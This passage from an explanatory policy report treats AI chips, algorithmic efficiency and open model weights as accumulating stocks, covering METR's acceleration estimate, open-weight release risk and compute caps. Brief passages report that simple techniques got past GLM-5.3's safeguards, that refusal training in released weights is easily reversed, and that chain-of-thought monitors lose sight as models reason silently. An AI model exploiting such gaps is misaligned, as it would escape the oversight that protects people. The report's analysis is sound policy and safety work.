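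A young chip fleet shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, unlike carbon dioxide in the air. A ban on new chips would therefore achieve little in its first two years and a great deal by its fifth. In practice, the decline would be smoother because chips fail at different ages.

Owners also have some control over how long a chip stays in service. They may replace a working chip because a newer one does the same calculations more cheaply. If they could not buy newer chips, they would have good reason to keep the old ones running, so a limit on purchases could lower δ.

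### How researchers measure better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers measure it by how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a task that needed 300 units of compute last year needs 100 this year, efficiency has tripled. Anthropic has sometimes called innovations that raise efficiency "compute multipliers", according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

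The most direct test is to train models with the old and the new method until they perform equally well, then compare the compute used. This is expensive for the largest models. Epoch AI instead uses the trend in capability scores and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Leading models have usually had more compute and newer methods at the same time, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

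An efficiency estimate may also hold only at the scale where researchers measured it. Suppose a new method cuts the compute for a small model from 100 units to 90, and for a large one from 100,000 units to 10,000. The efficiency multiplier is about 1.1 for a university laboratory training the small model and 10 for a company training the large one. A single figure for "algorithmic progress" would be wrong for at least one of them. A limit on the size of training runs would also prevent developers from using the part of the gain that appears only at large scale.

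Capability scores track the combined progress from compute and software without separating the two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covered as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024. A separate METR measure, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

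Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Progress can speed up because people have found a productive new approach, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is doing the research.

### Why knowledge hardly decays

A method doesn't wear out with use, so its δ is close to zero, and any number of developers can use it at once. A better method may replace it, but this adds to efficiency instead of reducing it, because developers could still go back to the old one. Knowledge of a method could disappear if everyone who understood it left without writing it down, but companies have strong reasons to prevent that.

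Secrecy is a more important limit. A method known to one company makes only that company more efficient until someone publishes it, leaks it or rediscovers it. Anthropic, for instance, removed information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it "could accelerate other AI developers". AI therefore has a public stock of knowledge and several private ones, and the public stock can grow suddenly without any new discovery.

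All carbon dioxide emissions join one global stock, but a secret method may stay inside one building for years. If the method leaks, the harm depends on how much it adds to what others already know and on how many chips they have.

### Effective compute

Knowledge of how to train models is useless without chips, and chips do more when people know how to use them well. Effective compute captures this by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency:

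effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Suppose the number of chips doubles in a year and developers devote the same share of chip time to training. Training compute then doubles as well. If efficiency also triples that year, effective compute grows sixfold.

| | Start of year | End of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
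| Effective compute | 100 | 600 | 6 times |

New chips alone would have added 100 of the 500 units, and better methods alone would have added 200. The other 200 come from running the better methods on the new chips. How much a new chip adds therefore depends on the methods researchers have developed, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide adds one ton to the stock regardless of what else people have emitted.

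Better methods also make every existing chip more useful. If owners retired 20% of their chips and bought none while efficiency tripled, effective compute would still grow to 2.4 times its original level. Hardware decay is therefore a poor indicator of whether the combined stock is shrinking.

Because chips and efficiency multiply, a speedup in overall progress requires a larger speedup in algorithmic progress if chip growth stays the same. To double the pace in this example, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 36 in a year, which is two of the old years' growth. If chips still only doubled, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of 18, or about 2.6 triplings in a year instead of one. Cotra reaches a similar speedup of roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

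### When the stock helps to produce its own additions

Models built from the stock of chips and algorithms can help researchers find better methods, which then become part of the stock. Carbon dioxide has no similar effect, since a ton of it in the air doesn't help anyone burn the next ton of coal. The people who worry most about AI helping to build its successors call this recursive self-improvement.

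The stock equation can include this by splitting the yearly addition into two parts. Let x be what people would add without AI's help, and let ρ (rho) be what each unit of the existing stock adds in a year by speeding up research. Then

S(t) = (1 − δ + ρ) S(t−1) + x(t)

If ρ is larger than δ, an extra unit today leads to more than one extra unit next year. The table shows what happens to one extra unit over time. The carbon row uses Newell and Pizer's decay rate, and the values of ρ are invented.

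| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, δ = 0.0083, ρ = 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge, δ = 0, ρ = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge, δ = 0, ρ = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| Knowledge, δ = 0, ρ = 0.3 | 1.30 | 3.71 | 13.79 |

The effect of an early addition to a self-reinforcing stock therefore grows over time, whereas the effect of an early ton of carbon dioxide shrinks slightly. But the reinforcement depends on current activity. If developers stopped using AI for research, ρ would fall to zero immediately, though the methods AI had already helped them find would remain.

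In the equation, a constant positive ρ gives steady exponential growth in the long run, and growth keeps accelerating only if ρ rises. Better models raise ρ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it.

Cotra, a METR employee writing in her own name, estimates how much AI must help researchers to double overall progress. She starts from algorithmic progress running two to three times as fast. Researchers need both labour and computers for experiments. In her simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.

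She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. In an invented example, each tripling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last. At one tripling a year, effort has to double each year, which a growing workforce and more computers might supply. At 2.6 triplings a year, it has to grow about sixfold each year. If people and computers still supply only a doubling, AI has to provide another factor of three every year to keep progress at the new pace.

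For this reason, Cotra estimates that Anthropic would now need a labour boost of around 10 times, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times. The closeness of the two numbers is weak evidence for either, because Cotra's depends on the assumed square root and staff may misjudge their own speed.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His inference assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

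### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

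The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. But the low end of the range, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's figure is lower when it includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

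Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it. METR's sample still covers only about a year, and scores on many of the tests are close to the maximum, which makes further gains harder to measure.

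METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, efficiency, broadly defined, must have started growing faster. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In the main estimate, the current pace is 1.9 times the old one. A simple calculation attributes about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase to AI, so the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

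Causes other than AI probably mattered more at first. METR thinks that non-AI factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, quotes an earlier Anthropic statement crediting that model's gains to human research. METR's estimate suggests that AI's share may have grown since then, but attributing progress to one cause is harder than measuring its pace.

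AI does not yet run the whole process. METR reports that AI cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". AI is better at narrower research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models must reproduce the results of published papers using the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later, but reproducing a study is easier than deciding which study to do.

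Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions listed in Bot Mutiny include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can see how fast a benchmark index rose, but not METR's most direct evidence on how fast efficiency grew.

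The hidden evidence may not make the case much stronger. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The redactions matter most for predictions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That extrapolation holds only if ρ keeps rising. One year at about double the old pace is equally compatible with a single step up to a new steady rate, and the redacted analysis of bottlenecks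 would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Google DeepMind's contrasting report

A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's own AI research and development from start to finish. It found that AI was automating some components of the work but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

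On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems.

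His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can do a large share of the research without changing the overall pace, if its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, but an interview is much weaker evidence of that than a new measurement would be.

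Google and Anthropic may also differ in how much AI actually speeds up their research. Companies use different models and organise their research differently, so ρ may differ between them. Both companies assessed progress partly with their own internal indices, so their results are hard to compare directly. The evidence for self-reinforcement is therefore fairly strong at one company and mixed across the industry.

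### Whether unused capacity is dangerous

Carbon dioxide warms the planet just by being in the atmosphere, but chips and algorithms can cause the harms people fear from AI only when someone uses them to train or run a model. Their use is also often beneficial, as in medicine and safety research. On this view, a regulator should charge for dangerous uses and leave the stocks alone.

The two stocks nevertheless determine how quickly and cheaply someone can produce a dangerous model. In the earlier illustration, a run of 10^26 operations occupied 32,000 chips for three months. If efficiency triples each year, the same performance needs only a ninth as much compute two years later. The same chips could reach it in ten days, or about 3,500 chips could reach it in three months. The run would also fall far below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the model would be just as capable.

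If developers keep their chips busy, dangerous activity tends to grow with the stock, even though the hazard comes from the activity and not the stock itself. A regulator can break that link by limiting use, but unused capacity, or overhang, may then build up. The limit also has to hold everywhere, which becomes harder as a dangerous run requires fewer chips, because more people can afford one and it is easier to hide. If there is some chance each year that someone will evade the limit, expected harm depends partly on the size of the stock.

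Under Anthropic's safety policy, rapid accumulation is a warning sign. According to Cotra, the company meets one threshold when it sees or expects capabilities advancing at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating that research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

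The present danger can still be low when a company reaches such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator who waited for the models themselves to become dangerous would have less time to respond, because the means of producing their successors would already be in place.

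## Model weights that cannot be recalled

Chips and training methods make a dangerous model easier to produce, but someone still has to produce it. Published or stolen weights are the closest thing in AI to a long-lived pollutant, because the model is already finished and its developer can no longer stop other people from running it.

Nuclear materials are easier to control than model weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limits on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights are a file, and someone who gives away a copy still has the original.

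### From one release to many copies

The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model's safety. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute them.

The model's 320 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 640 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Z.ai could delete its own file, but the other copies would keep working and their owners could keep sharing them. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone because customers held no copies.

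Most safeguards no longer apply once other people have a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans require control over access to the model. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is retained in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily.

Attackers may not even need to do that with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published the study, but a separate test of the previous version had a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks set by the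 nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Anyone who removes a model's refusals can publish the altered version, which then spreads like the original. When a model runs on a private machine, no outsider sees what the user asks for. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that this ends detection of misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

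A model as large as GLM-5.3 still needs a machine with several specialised chips. But Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

Theft also ends the developer's control, but it starts with fewer copies. If the thieves keep the weights secret, the danger depends on what that one group does with them. The developer can't rely on the weights staying secret, because it can't confirm that it has found every copy.

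Weights on a disk, like unused chips, harm nobody until someone runs them. A regulator can inspect a large data centre or order a company to stop a service, but nobody can stop everyone who holds a copy of the weights from using it. The hazard therefore takes the level form and continues every year after the last release.

### Adding releases up or taking the best one

Carbon dioxide accumulates by the ton, but it is less clear what to count for model weights. The number of copies is a poor measure, because once anyone can download a model for free, another copy adds little to what people can do with it. That depends more on their computing power.

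For many dangers, what matters is the most capable model available. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network will use the best model they can get and ignore the rest. The stock then works like a ratchet:

M(t) = max(M(t−1), m(t))

M(t) is the capability of the best open-weight model in year t, and m(t) is the capability of that year's new release. In the invented example below, three developers release models one after another, and each point of capability causes $1 million of harm a year.

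| Release | Capability | Sum of all releases | Extra yearly harm if releases add up, $ million | Best available | Extra yearly harm if only the best counts, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 180 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If the harms from releases add up, B does $40 million of harm a year regardless of when it is released. If only the best available release matters, B adds no harm because A is already available, and neither A nor B would have added any if C had come first. An earlier release can therefore make a later one harmless, whereas in the usual carbon model earlier emissions make the next ton more harmful.

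The cyber capabilities of the best open-weight models rose quickly in the summer of 2026. In June, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It then found that the newer Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and by September it had put GLM-5.3 first, as Fasano and colleagues report. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, resembles B in the table because it scored below an open-weight model that was already available, at least on a general index.

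Each kind of danger needs its own ratchet, because a model can be weaker overall but the best at biology. For fraud or attacks on many poorly protected targets, total use is a more useful measure than the maximum, because a cheap model may do more damage than a better one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

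The best available level can also rise without a new release if someone finds a way to get more out of a model that is already public.

The ratchet never moves back, but one developer's contribution to it can be short-lived. If nobody else would ever have matched C, its release adds $20 million of harm every year. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, C's release adds only $10 million in total. Unlike the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, the harm from a release therefore depends on how soon others would have caught up.

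### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. It measures the lag on a general capability index, as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best open-weight model from the United States, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

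In October, Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index limited to that field. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

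The two estimates differ partly because they concern different models. Epoch AI published its figure on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as a hosted service on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot promised that day to release the weights by 4 November.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days passed afterwards. GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months when Epoch AI made its estimate, so its lag at release would have been about two months shorter.

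The subject of the tests may explain some of the rest, but open-weight models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December model overall and a February model in cybersecurity. Raschka's figure therefore can't show whether the cyber gap has shrunk since October, which would require a cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

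There is also no clear trend in how far open models lag closed ones. Epoch AI put the general lag at around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer average for the first months of 2026. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2026.

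Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself may therefore have a longer lead than these estimates suggest.

### What a developer gains by withholding a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made comparable abilities available to everyone. GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, at 160 against 165, so the length of the delay depends on how similar two models must be to count as comparable.

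In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models were making the dispute over Mythos irrelevant. Anthropic's restrictions could not keep the capability from attackers permanently, but they gave defenders several months to find flaws.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability to when it becomes widely available. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while but argues against trying to block access indefinitely. As a capability became cheaper to reproduce, a permanent ban would have to cover more people and machines, and would become both more intrusive and less effective.

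Toner's objection applies to keeping a fixed capability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A limit on the frontier is more practical, because only a few organisations can afford the largest clusters.

### How danger can fall while the files remain

A well-kept file doesn't degrade, so the decay rate δ for the weights themselves is practically zero. The danger from them can still fall if their potential targets become harder to attack. For weights, the useful decay rate is the share of the danger that defenders remove each year.

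People can change this decay rate, unlike that of carbon dioxide, which nature largely sets. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do, and calls society's capacity to adapt "resilience". In this report's terms, a more resilient society has a higher δ.

The decay rate also determines how much harm defenders can prevent with a head start. Suppose a release would at first cause 100 units of harm a year, and defenders start adapting as soon as they can use the model. The table shows the effect of giving them access six months before everyone else.

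| Yearly fall in danger | Harm per year at release, after the head start | Share of total harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 29% |
| 20% | 89 | 11% |
| 5% | 97 | 3% |

A short delay avoids much of the worst harm if adaptation is fast, because that harm comes early, but if adaptation is slow, nearly all the harm is still to come when the delay ends.

If the developer also withholds the model from defenders, and the defenders do nothing in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm, which still starts at 100 units a year. But defenders can prepare without the model. Toner suggests educating the companies that run critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from major cyberattacks.

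### Software flaws and biological dangers

A software flaw is useless to attackers once every user has installed a fix, however many copies of the model exist. But fixes take time to reach users, and a published fix reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser before users received the updates, at a cost of about 1,000 dollars in computing per attack. Shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it would therefore raise δ directly.

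An attack also needs more than a flaw. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) notes that in the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to set up a harmful website and get people to visit it.

Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up attacks without causing a sudden jump in risk. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely kept the earlier view, but nervously, and expected an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry.

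The number of disclosed flaws doesn't settle the argument, because it also rises when defenders find more flaws to repair, as they should when they start to adapt. The number of successful attacks and the time that known flaws stay open would be better measures. Defenders also have to keep up with new code and stronger models. Even if they fix every flaw that one model finds, the next model may find others.

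If a model helped someone create a dangerous pathogen, no software update could protect people from it. Researchers would have to develop and test a vaccine or treatment, manufacturers would have to produce it, and health services would have to deliver it. By then the disease could have spread widely.

Some biological defences can be prepared in advance. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many pathogens. Screening might be in place fairly soon, but broad vaccines and drugs require long research projects. For biological dangers, δ is therefore probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, and a lag of three to seven months gives defenders little time. This makes the case for keeping dangerous biological capabilities out of open-weight models much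 stronger than the case for keeping out cyber capabilities.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail even against misuse, if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together or if infrastructure companies are very hard to reform. Toner is even less hopeful that adaptation will work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

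### What open release offers in return

Released weights are attractive partly because of the same permanence that makes them dangerous. AISI notes that the original provider can't change or withdraw an open-weight model that people already rely on. A hospital with its own copy of such a model could have kept using it when Anthropic suspended its two models. It could also keep patients' data on its own computers and adapt the model to its own work.

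Benefits accumulate too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers without a phone signal can diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones.

Open weights also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept in their criticism of GLM-5.3. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own code without sending that code to another company or having a provider's filter mistake its tests for an attack. Some kinds of safety research, including part of AISI's, require direct access to the weights. The Firefox experiments also helped defenders by showing how urgently software makers need to deliver fixes faster.

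Where the ratchet is the right measure, many of these benefits involve little extra danger. A model for cassava disease doesn't raise the highest level of cyber or biological capability available to attackers. A company could also publish an old closed model with little extra danger once an open-weight rival had overtaken it, unless the old model was still the best at something dangerous or was much cheaper to run.

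## What keeps accumulating when AI training is limited

A limit on training removes the danger of the runs it prevents, but companies can still buy chips and researchers can still improve their methods. Published weights also stay in circulation. Open-weight developers can keep catching up until they reach the limit, which could happen within a year if their lag behind the leading models stays at three to seven months. After that, anyone could keep a copy of a model as capable as the limit allows.

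### A two-year cap on training compute

Suppose a government caps training compute at its present level of 100 units for two years. As in the earlier invented example, the number of chips doubles and efficiency triples each year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute the chips would allow | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective compute without a cap | 100 | 600 | 3,600 |
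| Effective compute under a fixed cap of 100 | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Cap that would hold effective compute at 100 | 100 | 33 | 11 |

Under the fixed cap, effective compute still grows ninefold. To hold it constant, the government would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. It would also need to measure efficiency accurately. If it believed efficiency was only doubling each year and so halved the cap annually, effective compute would still more than double in two years.

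Fixed thresholds have already lost much of their effect. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less training compute than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If efficiency triples every year, this tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress.

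### Sudden jumps when a limit ends

If the government holds effective compute at 100 for two years and then lifts the cap, the overhang of unused capacity lets developers jump to 3,600, a 36-fold increase. If it instead keeps the cap itself fixed, effective compute reaches 900 before the cap is lifted, so the jump is only fourfold. The stricter limit prevents more progress while it lasts but allows a larger jump when it is lifted.

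Both jumps take developers to where they would have been without a cap. Overhang therefore makes progress more sudden but doesn't raise the end point, unless the cap somehow speeds up the growth of chips or methods.

Suddenness matters if people learn from each model before they train the next one. A 36-fold jump skips the intermediate models, in which people might have found a problem while it was still small. It also gives defenders less time to adapt to each new capability. Suppose developers cover two years of progress in three months, which is eight times as fast. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk, the total risk is unchanged if each advance carries a fixed risk (ζ = 1), but it is eight times as high if the hazard rises with the square of the speed (ζ = 2).

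If the danger comes mainly from living with capable models, it matters much less that the jump is sudden. The cap has still spared people up to two years of exposure.

A government can avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps. If it lets effective compute grow sixfold a year from 100, developers stay two years behind the uncapped path. But the overhang remains, and developers could use it at once if a country withdrew from an agreement or a company broke the rules. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly expects that a slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole the methods that American companies had accumulated during it.

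OpenAI may have produced an overhang by accident. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied how well the company's models predict text before later training, which is usually measured by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity (lower is better). OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

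One explanation comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum comments. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's model of about March 2026 as the product of two years of research coming together. gw treats this as the default explanation, though not a certain one. Researchers may also have worked faster with AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

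### Whether a cap also slows algorithmic progress

The example assumes that efficiency triples every year with or without a cap. But researchers test methods by training models, so a cap could slow their progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that many methods emerge only at larger scales. If so, algorithmic progress might be much slower when training runs cannot grow.

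The evidence from Anthropic weighs against the strongest version of this reply. Davidson points out that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute holding it back. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, although METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

The effect of a cap depends largely on which computing it covers. A limit on the size of a single run leaves developers free to carry out as many smaller experiments as their chips allow. It may even free up chips for those experiments, and efficiency could then grow faster than without the limit. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier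 without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

Small experiments can reveal large gains in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per run. The chip in the earlier illustration, which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish a run of that maximum size in about seven hours. At this scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. These experiments would not detect methods that help only in large runs, so they don't settle Davidson's question.

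A cap has a lasting effect if it slows the growth of the stocks. In the original example, developers reach 3,600 units of effective compute at the end of year two with or without a cap. Suppose instead that companies buy fewer chips because they can't use them for large training runs, and that research slows as well. If chips then grow by 50% a year and efficiency only doubles each year, developers reach 900 units when the cap is lifted after two years. If growth then returns to its old pace, they reach 3,600 about nine months later than they would have without the cap.

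Developers also use their models to do research. A cap keeps those models weaker, which lowers ρ, the rate at which the existing stock contributes to its own growth. The cap could therefore delay later models by more than this simple calculation suggests.

### Safety research as a protective stock

Safety research also builds a stock of knowledge, including methods for training models to behave well, noticing when they don't, and containing them. This knowledge makes a given level of capability less dangerous. A delay helps if safety knowledge grows faster than the dangerous stocks, so that researchers know more by the time developers reach that level.

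In the original example, a two-year cap gives safety researchers more time before models reach 600 units but no extra time before they reach 3,600. If the cap slows the growth of chips and methods as described above, researchers have two years and nine months before models reach 3,600 units, instead of two years.

However, the cap may also slow safety research, for instance because researchers can't study more capable models. If their work proceeds at 61% of its normal pace during the two capped years, the extra nine months only make up for the lost work. At any slower pace, the world would be less prepared for the 3,600-unit model than without the cap.

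Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models offer so much to learn from that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no measurement of how quickly safety knowledge grows, so this is his judgment.

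Safety knowledge can also lose its value. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Monitors then have less to read. How fast this protective stock decays therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and a limit on capability can keep existing methods useful while researchers look for better ones.

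Researchers also need a way to tell when the stock is large enough to resume training safely. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that this is unlikely to change soon. If he is right, a limit that depends on such evidence could last a long time, and overhang would grow the whole time.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

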